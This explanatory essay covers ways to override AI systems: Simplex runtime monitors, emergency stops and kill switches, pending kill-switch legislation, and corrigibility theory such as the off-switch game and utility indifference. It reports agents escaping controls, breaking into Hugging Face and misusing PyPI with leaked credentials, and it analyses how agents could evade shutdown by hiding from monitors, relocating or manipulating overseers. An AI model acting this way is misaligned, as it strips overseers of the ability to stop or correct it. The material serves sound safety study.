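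The safety proof is a short induction. The system starts with a stored safe plan. In each period it either replaces that plan with a new one that has passed the safety check or continues with the rest of the stored plan, so it always has a safe plan to follow. An unsafe plan from the backup fails the check, and if the check takes too long, the module stops checking and follows the stored plan.

A module that rejected every new plan would also satisfy this theorem. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second one, which gives conditions under which the primary keeps control throughout. Each of the primary's commands must leave some way to recover, the backup must find a suitable plan whenever one exists, and the module must accept every safe plan. Few real systems will meet the last two conditions perfectly, so some unnecessary interventions are likely.

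The proof still assumes a correct decision module, a safe first plan, knowledge of the current state and an accurate model of the machine. If the model is uncertain, the module has to check every outcome within known error bounds instead of one simulated path. Mehmood and colleagues don't think it is excessive to require an accurate model, since conventional control design requires one too.

They tested the architecture in two simulations. In the first, robots on a circle of radius 10 had to swap sides without coming within 1.7 units of each other. To provoke failures, the researchers cut short the optimisation that both controllers used to choose commands. With seven robots, the backup proposed a plan in which two paths crossed, and the stored plan kept the robots apart. With twelve, the module fell back on its stored plan ten times. All twelve reached their targets, and no two came closer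 than 1.724 units. Checking a seven-robot plan with sensor errors or disturbances took about two milliseconds on a laptop.

The second simulation sent groups of F-16s towards the centre of a circle. The backup was a set of neural networks, compressed from a collision-avoidance system that its designers had analysed mostly for two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks on their own let two pass within 175 feet, where anything under 500 feet counts as a near collision. Black-Box Simplex, set to maintain 1,500 feet, kept them 1,602 feet apart. With fifteen aircraft, the original system allowed a collision, while Black-Box Simplex kept a minimum of 1,500.5 feet. With four, both were safe, but the original system made the aircraft take much wider detours.

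These results show that the method can combine two unreliable controllers into a safe system when its model is right. They provide little evidence about how it performs when the model is wrong, because the same equations both checked the F-16s' plans and determined how the aircraft flew. The method could also be too slow for many aircraft. The simulator ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. At that rate, in the two seconds between decisions, a laptop could simulate fifteen aircraft only about seven seconds ahead. Seven seconds may be too short for a plan that has to end with all of them flying apart.

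Black-Box Simplex returns control to the primary controller as soon as a new plan passes the check. An earlier design, Neural Simplex, also let a learned controller regain control after an intervention, and it retrained that controller during operation to make it safer. Such retraining may reduce the need for interventions, but it could also let the controller learn to anticipate them.

### Tests with learned controllers

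Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, put a Simplex system on one-tenth-scale racing cars. Twenty times a second, their monitor had 25 milliseconds to compute a chain of boxes containing every position the car could reach in the next second. It switched to the backup if a box touched a wall, an obstacle or the predicted path of another car. The primary regained control after its proposals had been safe for 30 consecutive periods, or 1.5 seconds.

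They tried three primary controllers in simulation, at three speeds and two levels of traffic, with and without obstacles. Five one-minute runs of each combination make 60 runs per controller:

| Primary controller | Runs with a collision, no override | Runs with a collision, Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a fixed path | 34 | 0 |
| Neural network steering from camera images | 41 | 12 |
| Steers towards the widest gap | 6 | 10 |

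Musau and colleagues report that collisions fell under Simplex for all three controllers, but their figures show a rise for the gap-following one. All ten of its collisions under Simplex occurred at the lowest speed in the lighter traffic, where it had none without Simplex. The team had not verified the backup, a gap follower that drove at no more than 0.3 metres per second and stopped near obstacles. The other cars travelled at 0.5 metres per second, so they may have run into the car after the backup slowed or stopped it.

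In later experiments, having the monitor look more than one second ahead eliminated the collisions, but the backup then drove much more of the time. Uncertainty also reduced the neural network's share of the driving. The network drove 80% of the time when the monitor assumed an exact model and had the car's true position. With 20% uncertainty in the model's parameters, its share fell to 63%. When the monitor also estimated the car's position from sensor data, the share was 58%, and at 45% uncertainty it was under 2%. On the real car's computer, the calculation exceeded its 25-millisecond limit in at most 0.03% of periods on average.

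Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) at the Sant'Anna School in Pisa focused on isolating the monitor. In *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, they ran the learned controller and the safety functions on one chip, separated by a hypervisor, software that gives each side its own processors and memory. The safety side read the sensors it needed and controlled the motors, while the learned side could only propose commands.

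The first machine was an inverted pendulum, which a small neural network kept upright. The backup was a standard linear controller, and the monitor checked whether the state was inside an ellipsoid from which the backup should be able to recover. After someone pushed the pendulum, the monitor switched to the backup in time and later returned control to the network. The slowest of 10,000 recorded cycles took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available.

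The theory behind this monitor is sound, but the implementation omits the one-step-ahead prediction of the state that NASA's second condition requires. Nesti and colleagues skipped it because computing time was limited and the ellipsoid was probably much smaller than the true recoverable region. To check the ellipsoid, they simulated recoveries from points on its boundary while varying the model's parameters by 5%. They found no failures but acknowledge that such sampling "cannot provide an absolute guarantee".

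The second machine was a rover in a corridor, whose monitor measured the distance to obstacles with a laser scanner. The monitor lowered the speed limit as obstacles got closer, then triggered a stop that a person had to acknowledge. The team set the distances for these responses by experiment because the wheels slipped on the floor. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond scan. In a simulated attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the monitor limited the speed near the walls and the rover finished the course.

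These demonstrations covered a few runs and left out sensor faults. Three of the seven researchers hold shares in the company that makes the hypervisor. The rover shows how an override can stay outside a learned controller's reach on a shared chip, but the network used the same laser distances as the monitor, so one bad scan could cause errors in both.

### What the aviation standard requires

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) sets out how an aircraft maker can use this architecture to seek approval for a function that it can't certify by the usual methods, such as a learned controller or an off-the-shelf product. The monitor, the switch and the recovery function must all be *assured*, meaning there is enough evidence that they meet an acceptable level of rigour. A fourth assured part, the input manager, checks data from unassured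 sources before the others may use it, for example by comparing independent measurements with known models of behaviour. Under this rule, the relay on the test track could not use a distance estimate from the primary controller unless the input manager had checked it first.

In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain the reasoning behind the standard, which they helped revise. The safety parts need the same level of assurance that the function they supervise would otherwise have needed. Every operating point must have a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. Where either is missing, the designers must add it or forbid operation there. This requirement, called coverage in the standard, applies to operating conditions and doesn't establish that the designers have thought of every hazard.

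ASTM lists the 2021 edition as active, and its 2026 collection of standards appears to include it unchanged. Guidance on developing the learned components is less settled. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are preparing a joint process standard for machine learning in aircraft. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025, when the two bodies hoped to publish the final version in June 2026. After June 2026, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, still described it as in development. EUROCAE's *WG-114* work programme schedules a separate study for June 2027 of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that trained the rover's network.

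EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal in 2026 would apply them to specific areas of aviation. In September 2026, EASA (2026) was still presenting the first one as a proposed amendment. Grosvenor and colleagues, whose company builds systems of this kind, see aviation, space and nuclear guidance converging on independent checks of learned components, but note that this guidance is not a single certification regime.

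The table below sorts the main assumptions behind the four technical studies by how they are supported. "Proved" means that a theorem establishes the assumption, "tested" means that trials support it, and "supposed" means that the result depends on it without proof or testing.

| Assumption | Slagel and colleagues | Mehmood and colleagues | Musau and colleagues | Nesti and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
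| The switching rule preserves safety if the model is right | Proved, checked by computer | Proved by hand | Tested, with collisions remaining | Tested |
| The monitor knows the true state | Supposed | Supposed, or known within error bounds | Partly tested with estimated positions | Supposed |
| The model matches the machine | Supposed | Supposed | Tested in six validation runs | Tested by varying parameters (pendulum) and by braking trials (rover) |
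| The monitor responds in time | Supposed, given a limit on *τ* | Proved unnecessary for the check, if the stored plan still runs | Tested, with rare overruns | Tested, with no overruns recorded |
| The backup can recover | Proved separately for each example | Checked during operation | Supposed | Tested |
| The safety rule includes every relevant hazard | Supposed | Supposed | Supposed | Supposed |

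## The second view: cut power, compute or access with no backup controller

A plain cut-off stops a machine by taking away something it needs, such as power, compute or a network connection, without handing control to a backup. It doesn't need most of the assumptions behind Simplex. Designers don't have to work out a safe set, prove that a backup can recover, or predict the machine's state after one more control period. But they do have to know what the machine runs on, where to interrupt the supply, and that the machine will do no serious harm once it stops.

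On the test track, the cut-off could be a button that interrupts the current holding the car's brakes open. An operator beside the track recognises the mirrored wall and presses the button. This is a strong bypass because the car's world model plays no part in noticing the danger, carrying the command or applying the brakes, and an electrician could check all of its parts in an afternoon. It also covers hazards that nobody listed in advance, whereas the four technical studies of Simplex all had to assume that their safety rules included every relevant hazard. The button works the same way whether the car is heading for a wall, a track marshal or a fallen tree, as long as the danger comes from the car's movement.

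In exchange, the designers lose any guarantee that the stop will come in time. A car at 20 metres per second that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop, and an operator who takes one second to react adds another 20. A Simplex monitor calculates the stopping distance before it accepts a command, whereas an operator with the button has to judge it by eye.

### The industrial emergency stop

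IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories by what happens to the power. A category 0 stop immediately removes power from the motors and other actuators, and the machine coasts or brakes mechanically to a halt. A category 1 stop keeps the power on while the drives slow the machine under control, then removes it when the machine is at rest. A category 2 stop also slows the machine under control but leaves the power on afterwards.

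An emergency stop has to be category 0 or category 1, depending on the machine's risks. A heavy spindle might coast for a minute after power is cut, but its motor could stop it in seconds. However, a category 1 stop depends on whatever controls the deceleration. Designers often limit this dependence with a timer that cuts the power after a fixed delay, even if the machine is still moving. If an AI controlled the deceleration, an error in its model of the track could affect the stop only until the timer ran out.

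In the usual circuit, current flows through every stop button on the machine and energises the coil of a contactor, a heavy relay that connects the motors to their power supply. Pressing any button forces its contacts apart and breaks the circuit. The coil then loses its current, a spring opens the contactor, and the motors lose power. The 1997 edition of the standard required a category 0 emergency stop to use only hard-wired electromechanical parts and not to depend on software or a communications network. Later editions also allow electronic safety systems of proven reliability.

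A circuit could work the other way round, so that pressing the button sends a current to a device that trips the supply. It would work just as well when new, but if a wire later broke, nobody would know until someone pressed the button. Suppose a wire breaks once in 20 years on average and the staff test the button once a year. A break then goes unnoticed for about six months, so the button is dead about 2.5% of the time. In the closed loop, the same break stops the machine immediately. This causes one unnecessary stop every 20 years on average, but a broken wire never disables the button unnoticed. Railway air brakes use the same principle. Air pressure holds them off, so a burst hose stops the train. Many nuclear reactors also use it, with control rods that drop when their magnets lose power.

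Some faults in the loop don't stop the machine. A short circuit across a button keeps the current flowing even when someone presses the button, and a contactor's contacts can weld shut. Because the cutoff itself can fail, machines with serious hazards have two loops and two contactors in series, with a safety relay that compares them and blocks a restart if they disagree.

After an emergency stop, a person has to go to the button that was pressed and reset it by hand. The reset only permits a restart, which needs a separate command. Otherwise the machine could start moving again while a worker's arm was still inside it. The rule resembles the latched form of Simplex, except that the primary controller cannot release the latch by itself. In contrast, much of the software that runs large computing services automatically restarts any program that stops unexpectedly. An operator who only kills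 an AI agent's process may find it running again seconds later, so the cut-off has to disable the automatic restart as well.

### Watchdogs and heartbeats

Unlike an emergency stop button, which somebody must press, a *watchdog* acts automatically when an expected signal fails to arrive. It is usually a timer on a separate circuit that counts down from, say, half a second. The program it supervises resets the timer on each pass through its main loop. If the program crashes or hangs, the resets stop, the timer reaches zero, and the circuit restarts the processor or cuts power to the actuators.

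Simple watchdogs miss some faults. For example, a small clock-driven routine may keep resetting the timer while the main program hangs. Some designs therefore also treat a reset that comes too early as a fault, and others send the program a changing question and accept only the correct answer.

None of these designs can detect a false belief. A primary controller that mistakes a mirrored wall for open road has no internal fault, so it will keep resetting its watchdog on schedule until the car hits the wall. An override channel therefore needs a signal that comes from somewhere other than the AI.

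A *heartbeat* is a regular message that confirms its sender is still present. If the operator's console sends the heartbeat and a relay in the car applies the brakes when the messages stop, a failed console or a broken antenna stops the car just as a deliberate command would. The dead man's handle in a train cab uses the driver's grip as the signal. Technicians who work close to industrial robots often hold a three-position switch that lets the robot move only while they keep it half pressed. Either letting go or squeezing hard stops the robot, because a frightened person may do either.

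Designers have to decide how long the relay should wait before braking when messages stop arriving. Suppose the console sends ten heartbeats a second and the radio link loses 1% of them at random. If the relay brakes after three missing messages in a row, the car will stop for no reason slightly less than once per day of continuous driving. If it waits for five, this will happen about once in 32 years. But a car moving at 20 metres per second could then travel up to 10 metres before the brakes engage, instead of 6. Real radio links tend to lose messages in bursts, for instance when the car passes behind a building, so false stops would be more frequent. Anyone who jams the radio can also stop the car.

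### Levels at which to stop an AI

An AI model in a data center depends on a series of supplies rather than a single motor that can be disconnected. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sorts the possible interventions into levels, from physical hardware up to the software through which an AI acts. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", who have the technical control to stop the AI and may not be the company that developed it. The table below applies this scheme to five levels.

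| Level | What the cut-off does | Who can carry it out | What else it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Disconnects a processor or withholds an authorisation it needs | The data center's operator, or the issuer of the authorisation | Other work on that chip, or on every chip with the same issuer |
| Data center | Removes power from some racks or from the whole building | The site's owner or the cloud company | Every customer's work on those machines |
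| Network | Blocks one address or severs a connection | The operator of the network | Anything from one machine's traffic to that of a whole site; the model itself keeps running |
| Model service | Closes an account or stops the model from producing outputs | The developer or the cloud company that hosts the model | Anything from one user's access to every product that uses the model |
| Agent software | Ends a session or withdraws the agent's credentials | The organisation that deployed the agent | Anything from one task to all of that organisation's agents |

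Cutting off an AI at the hardware level leaves it less software to tamper with, but often interrupts more unrelated work. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that interventions at the same level also vary in breadth, and the right one depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the developer can restrict that customer's access. If an agent has escaped its test environment without its operator's knowledge, several companies may have to combine broader measures. Whoever orders the stop must first find out where the incident originates, the least disruptive way to halt it, who owns that mechanism, and how to confirm that it worked, whereas a factory answers these questions when it installs a stop button.

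Some proposals would build a heartbeat into the chips. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall reports that Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested making each data-center chip stop unless it received a message from the authorities every minute. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed a related "operating license" that would prevent chips from running without a valid authorisation. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, the think tank says that versions of the technology exist but would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to get around them, and that countries with access to such chips would have to coordinate to ensure that all cutting-edge chips had the technology.

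Such a chip would have to check that each message was genuine and recent, using a clock that other software could not change. Otherwise an AI or a thief could record a valid message and replay it. The timeout has the same trade-off as the car's. With a one-minute limit, a model could run for up to a minute after the authorities decided to stop it, and a one-minute failure at the issuer would halt every chip that depends on it. A licence that lasted a day would keep the chips running through most failures but would be far too slow for an emergency.

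Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a software product called Agent Kill Switch, which lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or, in an emergency, a company's entire account. The product then blocks the credentials the agent needs, and the company says the order holds "even if the agent tries to evade it". Blocking credentials does not require the agent to read or accept anything, but it only works on credentials the operator knows about. During its attack on PyPI, Mythos 5 opened its own account and later used credentials that had leaked from a stranger's machine. Blocking the credentials it started with would not have affected that account or the leaked credentials.

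OpenAI changed its own procedure after its agents escaped their controls and together broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios reports that an AI monitor now reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. As in a closed-loop circuit, the default when in doubt is to stop, but a person still has to stop the activity. OpenAI aims to fully automate the procedure for severe cases, and says the monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The trigger is the weak point, because reading an agent's reasoning can pass the agent's mistaken beliefs on to the monitor, as happened in Anthropic's study.

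Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list interruptibility among ten principles for managing AI agents, separately from runtime assurance. Their report accompanies the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities. The interruptibility principle places override mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, the cycle in which the agent reads its context and chooses its next action. A gateway that withdraws the agent's credentials would therefore qualify, unlike an order typed into the prompt.

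Interruptibility in this sense also includes reversing the agent's effects, which an industrial emergency stop does not do. Cutting off Mythos 5 after it had published its package would have left the package on PyPI, where others could install it. To undo an agent's work, operators need a reliable record of what it did and the cooperation of everyone whose systems it changed. Bengio and colleagues note that responsibility for managing agents is spread across developers, deployers, cloud providers and open-source projects, and that the evidence behind their ten principles varies considerably in maturity.

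### Who could order a stop

In 2026, politicians in the United States made several proposals to require kill switches by law. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill by Representative Ted Lieu, is the most detailed. The U.S. House of Representatives lists it as H.R. 9917, introduced on 23 July 2026, and it was still in committee in mid-September. It would apply to companies that offer an AI system to others if they earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year and the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices. The Department of Homeland Security could revise these definitions.

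Each company would have to maintain the technical ability to stop the model from running, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. When writing the detailed rules, the department would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing the model or disabling one of its capabilities. The Office of Congressman Lieu describes this as matching the government's tools to the severity of the incident. One of the measures is to move operations that depend on the AI to a backup system or an earlier version, which is part of the first view.

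The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a stop after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would carry out the order, preserve the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and its activity records, and confirm that it had complied, which the department would verify by audit or inspection. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. Disobeying it could cost up to $20 million a day.

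Before issuing an order, the Secretary must determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. The definition includes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage from unintended behaviour. It also includes interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitor, and the pursuit of a goal that nobody intended, so the Secretary would not always have to wait for physical or financial harm. However, the definition excludes events in "red-teaming or other structured testing". This is an odd gap in a law about loss of control, since all four of Anthropic's break-ins began as structured tests. Lawyers could argue about whether the exclusion still applied once a model had left the exercise.

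The bill also leaves open how the cut-off should work. It doesn't require the path to bypass the AI, and its audits come after an order, so a faulty mechanism could go unnoticed until the government needed it, like the broken wire in the open circuit. The department could address both problems in its rules.

California has paid more attention to testing. On 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which gave a state agency until 16 November to assess several possible changes to the law. One would require a kill switch for frontier models, the most capable ones, with an independent organisation continually verifying that it worked. The order did not give anyone the power to stop a model. Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order revived parts of a bill Newsom had vetoed in 2024,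 including the kill switch.

Recommendations that the Governor of California announced on 18 November would require companies to develop verified protocols for containing and shutting down their models, and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). According to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), the state could use this power if a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong, and developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they could shut them down. Companies would report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. The legislature, which returns on 7 December, would still have to turn all of this into law.

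In Washington, Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy published an outline of a SAFE AI Act on 19 November that includes emergency authority to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Feldgoise and colleagues also point to a Senate bill, S. 5417, and to kill-switch legislation from Representative Kean. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that neither the SAFE AI outline nor California's announcement specifies what evidence would justify a stop. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, finds it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. Lieu's bill is less open to this objection because it defines its incidents, but officials would still have to decide what goal a developer had intended.

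Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that in September the UK government rejected calls for a kill switch. The line quoted in the headline is about superintelligences "created in the US", and Britain's power over those is limited. A British order could cut off a data center in Britain or block access from British networks, but it could not stop a model running in Virginia unless an American company or official cooperated.

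### The objection that there is no single plug

Critics of the kill switch object that a large AI system cannot be shut off at a single point. A company can turn off one server, but Axios notes that powerful systems run across many. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told Hall that the idea of one switch for such a web of interconnected technologies is "reductive". Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy that the developer cannot stop. Bengio and colleagues estimate that such open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, so cutting off the developer's own service would leave fairly capable systems running elsewhere.

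Supporters of cut-offs reply that most stops don't have to be global. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall that stopping an AI everywhere would be "an almost impossible thing to do", but that a local cut-off is probably trivial: "You literally unplug a cable." He thinks local measures could have been enough for the incidents so far. That is plausible for agents running on their developers' own servers, because the developers could have cut them off as soon as they noticed the problem. For the worst cases, Vermeer has explored "hunter/killer" AI agents that would track down and disrupt a rogue system. Using such agents would make the override depend on another AI's world model.

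Operators can also combine cut-offs. If the agent's software fails to stop, the model service closes its account, and if that fails, the data center disconnects it. If three such layers each fail one time in five and their failures are independent, all three will fail together once in 125 attempts. But layers that depend on the same alarm are not independent, because a missed detection leaves all of them idle. Axios reports that when Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, 20 escaped detection in all ten trials, and the monitoring caught only eight every time. For an AI on known servers, detecting the problem may therefore be harder than disconnecting the machine.

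Someone must also be willing to act on the alarm. Vermeer doubts that companies have the incentive to use a kill switch, even where building one is easy, because a shutdown costs them money and may help their competitors. Broader cut-offs make this problem worse, because stopping a whole model service interrupts customers unconnected to the incident and may itself cause harm. A company that can suspend a single agent has less reason to hesitate, which is a practical reason to have narrow cut-offs as well as broad ones.

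A cut-off also works only if the AI still runs on power and compute that its operators control. An AI that expected a shutdown could move its work to other machines first, or behave well whenever somebody was likely to be watching. According to Axios, researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. Better circuits and more layers of protection make evasion harder but don't remove an AI's reason to try it.

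## The third view: build acceptance of shutdown into the AI

A planner that expects an override can act before it comes. Suppose the car on the test track earns 10 points for finishing a lap, and its operator stops it by radio on one lap in five. If the car stays in radio range, it loses an average of 2 points a lap. If it takes a longer route behind a hill, where the radio doesn't reach, it loses only 1 point in extra time, so it goes behind the hill. With a less reliable radio that lost half of the operator's commands, the car would lose only 1 point a lap by staying in range, and the detour would gain it nothing. Making an override more reliable can therefore give the planner a reason to avoid it.

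The strongest argument for the third view is that anticipating shutdown can affect every choice the AI makes before the moment of danger, including choices that no monitor checks. A more capable planner will also find more ways around an external switch. If the AI had no motive to look for them, a missed gap would matter less.

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that the motive to weaken an override doesn't depend on the AI's goal. He considers an agent that treats its goal as settled, meaning that it sees an override neither as evidence about the goal nor as a correction of its own mistakes. For such an agent, the chance of an override lowers the expected success of the goal, even if the goal is human welfare. A welfare goal rules out killing people but not manipulating the few who can trigger the override. If a hundred people oversee a system that serves eight billion, and the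 goal adds up everyone's welfare equally, ruining all hundred lives would lower the total by about one part in eighty million. Clark concedes that researchers dispute how common such agents are. He also notes that the motive leads to action only when the agent has some way of weakening the override whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets out formal requirements for a corrigible agent: it shuts down when someone presses the button, neither prevents nor causes the press, builds only successors that also obey the button, and otherwise pursues its normal goal. These requirements conflict more than they seem to, as an example in *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) shows. An agent crosses a grid towards a target. One tile on the way sometimes triggers a shutdown request, and a button elsewhere disables such requests. By default,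 the agent goes straight to the target and refuses any request. If designers forbid refusal, it makes a detour to press the disabling button. If they reward acceptance, it loops back over the tile until it gets a request.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, looked for a goal that would give the agent its own reason to leave the switch alone. Their robot's goal is to maximise the human's utility, but it is uncertain what that utility is. It can bypass the human and act at once, which yields an unknown utility *U*; switch itself off, which yields 0; or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

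Suppose the car proposes to drive on, and its operator would value this at 10 if the road is open and at −50 if it ends in a wall. The car is 90% sure the road is open. Driving on without waiting for her decision is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. If the car waits and the operator always decides correctly, she lets it drive on only when the road is open, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The car prefers to keep its off switch because her decision gives it information it lacks.

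Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this in general. If the human is rational, waiting is never worse than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. But the robot has to treat a press as evidence about whether the action is good. If it models the press as a random event, like a lightning strike, waiting gives it a fixed chance of *U* and otherwise 0, which can never beat the better of acting and switching off.

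People also make mistakes. An autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. When the robot's belief about *U* is a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², its incentive to wait is

Δ = *σ*² E[*π*′] − |*μ*| Pr(*C*).

Here *π* is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead, and *π*′ is how fast that probability rises with *U*, so E[*π*′] roughly measures how good her judgement is. Pr(*C*) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait for her when it is uncertain about *U* and she judges well, and less reason when it starts with a strong opinion.

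This makes deference depend on the AI's world model, so the car defers less as its confidence rises, even when it is wrong. Suppose the operator chooses wrongly with the same probability whether the road is open or not. If the car is 90% confident that the road is open, it prefers to wait for her as long as it thinks she errs less than about 36% of the time. At 99% confidence the limit falls to about 5%, and at 99.9% to about 0.5%. A car that is 99.9% sure the mirrored wall is open road will therefore bypass an operator who is right 99 times in 100.

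An AI may have reason to avoid shutdown even when its operator is perfectly rational, if the two see different things. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the model to this case and finds new incentives to disable the switch. Suppose the operator can't tell whether a shape is a wall or a projected image, so she sensibly stops the car either way. A car that believes it can recognise the image expects to lose 10 by asking her. Bypassing her is good for everyone if the car is right, but it will hit the wall if it is wrong.

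Designers can't fix this by making the AI as uncertain as possible. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. More uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less able to choose well, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions available. The model also covers only one decision, and the human's choice is the robot's only source of information. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed, and decide for itself.

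### Carey's sign error

The theorem assumes that the robot reasons correctly about what the human might want. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what happens when a programming error breaks that assumption, which is exactly the kind of case designers want a shutdown button for. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game.

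In Carey's game, the AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52*θ*. The parameter *θ* describes the human's wishes. It is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. The risky action is therefore worth 2 if *θ* is 0 and −50 if *θ* is 1. The human recommends an action, and the AI uses the recommendation to learn about *θ*.

There is a 10% chance that the programmers got a sign wrong, so that the AI maximises 2 + 52*θ* instead. It then values the risky action at 2 or 54, both more than 1, and takes it whatever the human recommends. Learning more about *θ* doesn't help, because the error is in how the AI uses *θ*. The chance that the sign is wrong and *θ* is 1 is 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%, and the loss of 50 in that case contributes −2.5 to the expected value of the game. All the other cases together can contribute at most 1.45, so the human would do better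 not to switch the AI on.

Adding a shutdown option partway along the risky path changes nothing if the AI decides whether to use it. The faulty AI expects up to 54 from carrying on and 0 from shutting down, so it ignores the instruction. Carey then hard-codes the shutdown so that the instruction takes effect whatever the AI has calculated. The human can now always recommend the safe action, and order a shutdown if the AI takes the risky path anyway. A sound AI earns 1 and a faulty one is shut down and earns 0, so the expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

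The gain disappears once the AI can reach the same outcome without passing through the state where the shutdown works. The AI knows about the hard-coding and expects the human might order a shutdown, so the faulty version avoids that state. The −2.5 returns, and no strategy gives the human a positive expected value.

Carey concludes that designers should look for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions than the off-switch theorem, which assumes that the AI's whole picture of human wishes is sound. A weaker assumption would be that one small verified module works correctly. Sha argues similarly for a simple, trusted core, but Carey's last case shows that a verified module protects people only if the AI can't or doesn't want to bypass it.

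A sign error is an extreme fault, and Carey chose the numbers to make the loss large. But he notes that a wrong prior or a badly set discount rate can cause the same problem, and an AI that allowed for every possible error of this kind would have to consider far more hypotheses than any computer could handle.

### Removing the switch from the AI's calculations

Another approach is to stop the AI's beliefs about the switch from affecting its plans at all. *Utility indifference* does this by compensating the agent for being shut down. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the aim as combining two utility functions with a switch between them, so that the AI wants to preserve the switch but has no wish to cause or prevent its use. Let *U*ₙ be the utility of the normal task and *U*ₛ the utility of shutting down properly. The agent receives *U*ₙ if nobody presses the button. If somebody does,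 it receives

*U*ₛ + E[*U*ₙ | no press] − E[*U*ₛ | press].

If the probability of a press is *p*, the expected value of any plan is (1 − *p*) E[*U*ₙ | no press] + *p* E[*U*ₙ | no press], since the two *U*ₛ terms cancel on average. This sum equals E[*U*ₙ | no press], which does not depend on *p*, so the car no longer gains by driving behind the hill. The detour would still lose it 1 point, so it stays in radio range.

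The same result means that an indifferent agent has no reason to keep the button working, because it plans exactly as if nobody will press it. If it can reuse the button's parts for a gain of 0.1, it will take the button apart. Carey found this brittleness in a simple form of indifference, where the AI was safe if avoiding the button left it slightly worse off but dangerous if avoiding it left it slightly better off. Giving the AI a large fixed reward for shutdown doesn't solve the problem either, because the sound AI then shuts down too and does no work.

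The agent may even want to cause a press. If a coin toss gives it a reward of 10 for heads and nothing for tails, it can arrange for someone to press the button whenever the coin lands tails. "No press" then implies heads, and the agent's expected reward given no press rises from 5 to 10. A later version, *causal indifference*, avoids this by calculating the expected reward as if an outside intervention had set the button's state, so the agent can't learn about the coin from the button. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) reports that this version also gives the agent reason to prepare for shutdown and to avoid building successors that can't be stopped. Causal indifference still gives the agent no reason to keep the human properly informed.

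*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) changes the world model instead of the reward. The agent learns a model of the real world, and the designers construct a second model that deliberately differs from it. The agent finds the best action in the second model and performs it in the real world. Holtman introduces the idea with a game in which a player throws two dice and adds them up. The altered model is the same except that one die has a six on every side. For an emergency stop, the designers could remove the button from the planning model. Plans in that model then gain nothing by guarding the button or getting around it, however much the agent knows about the real one.

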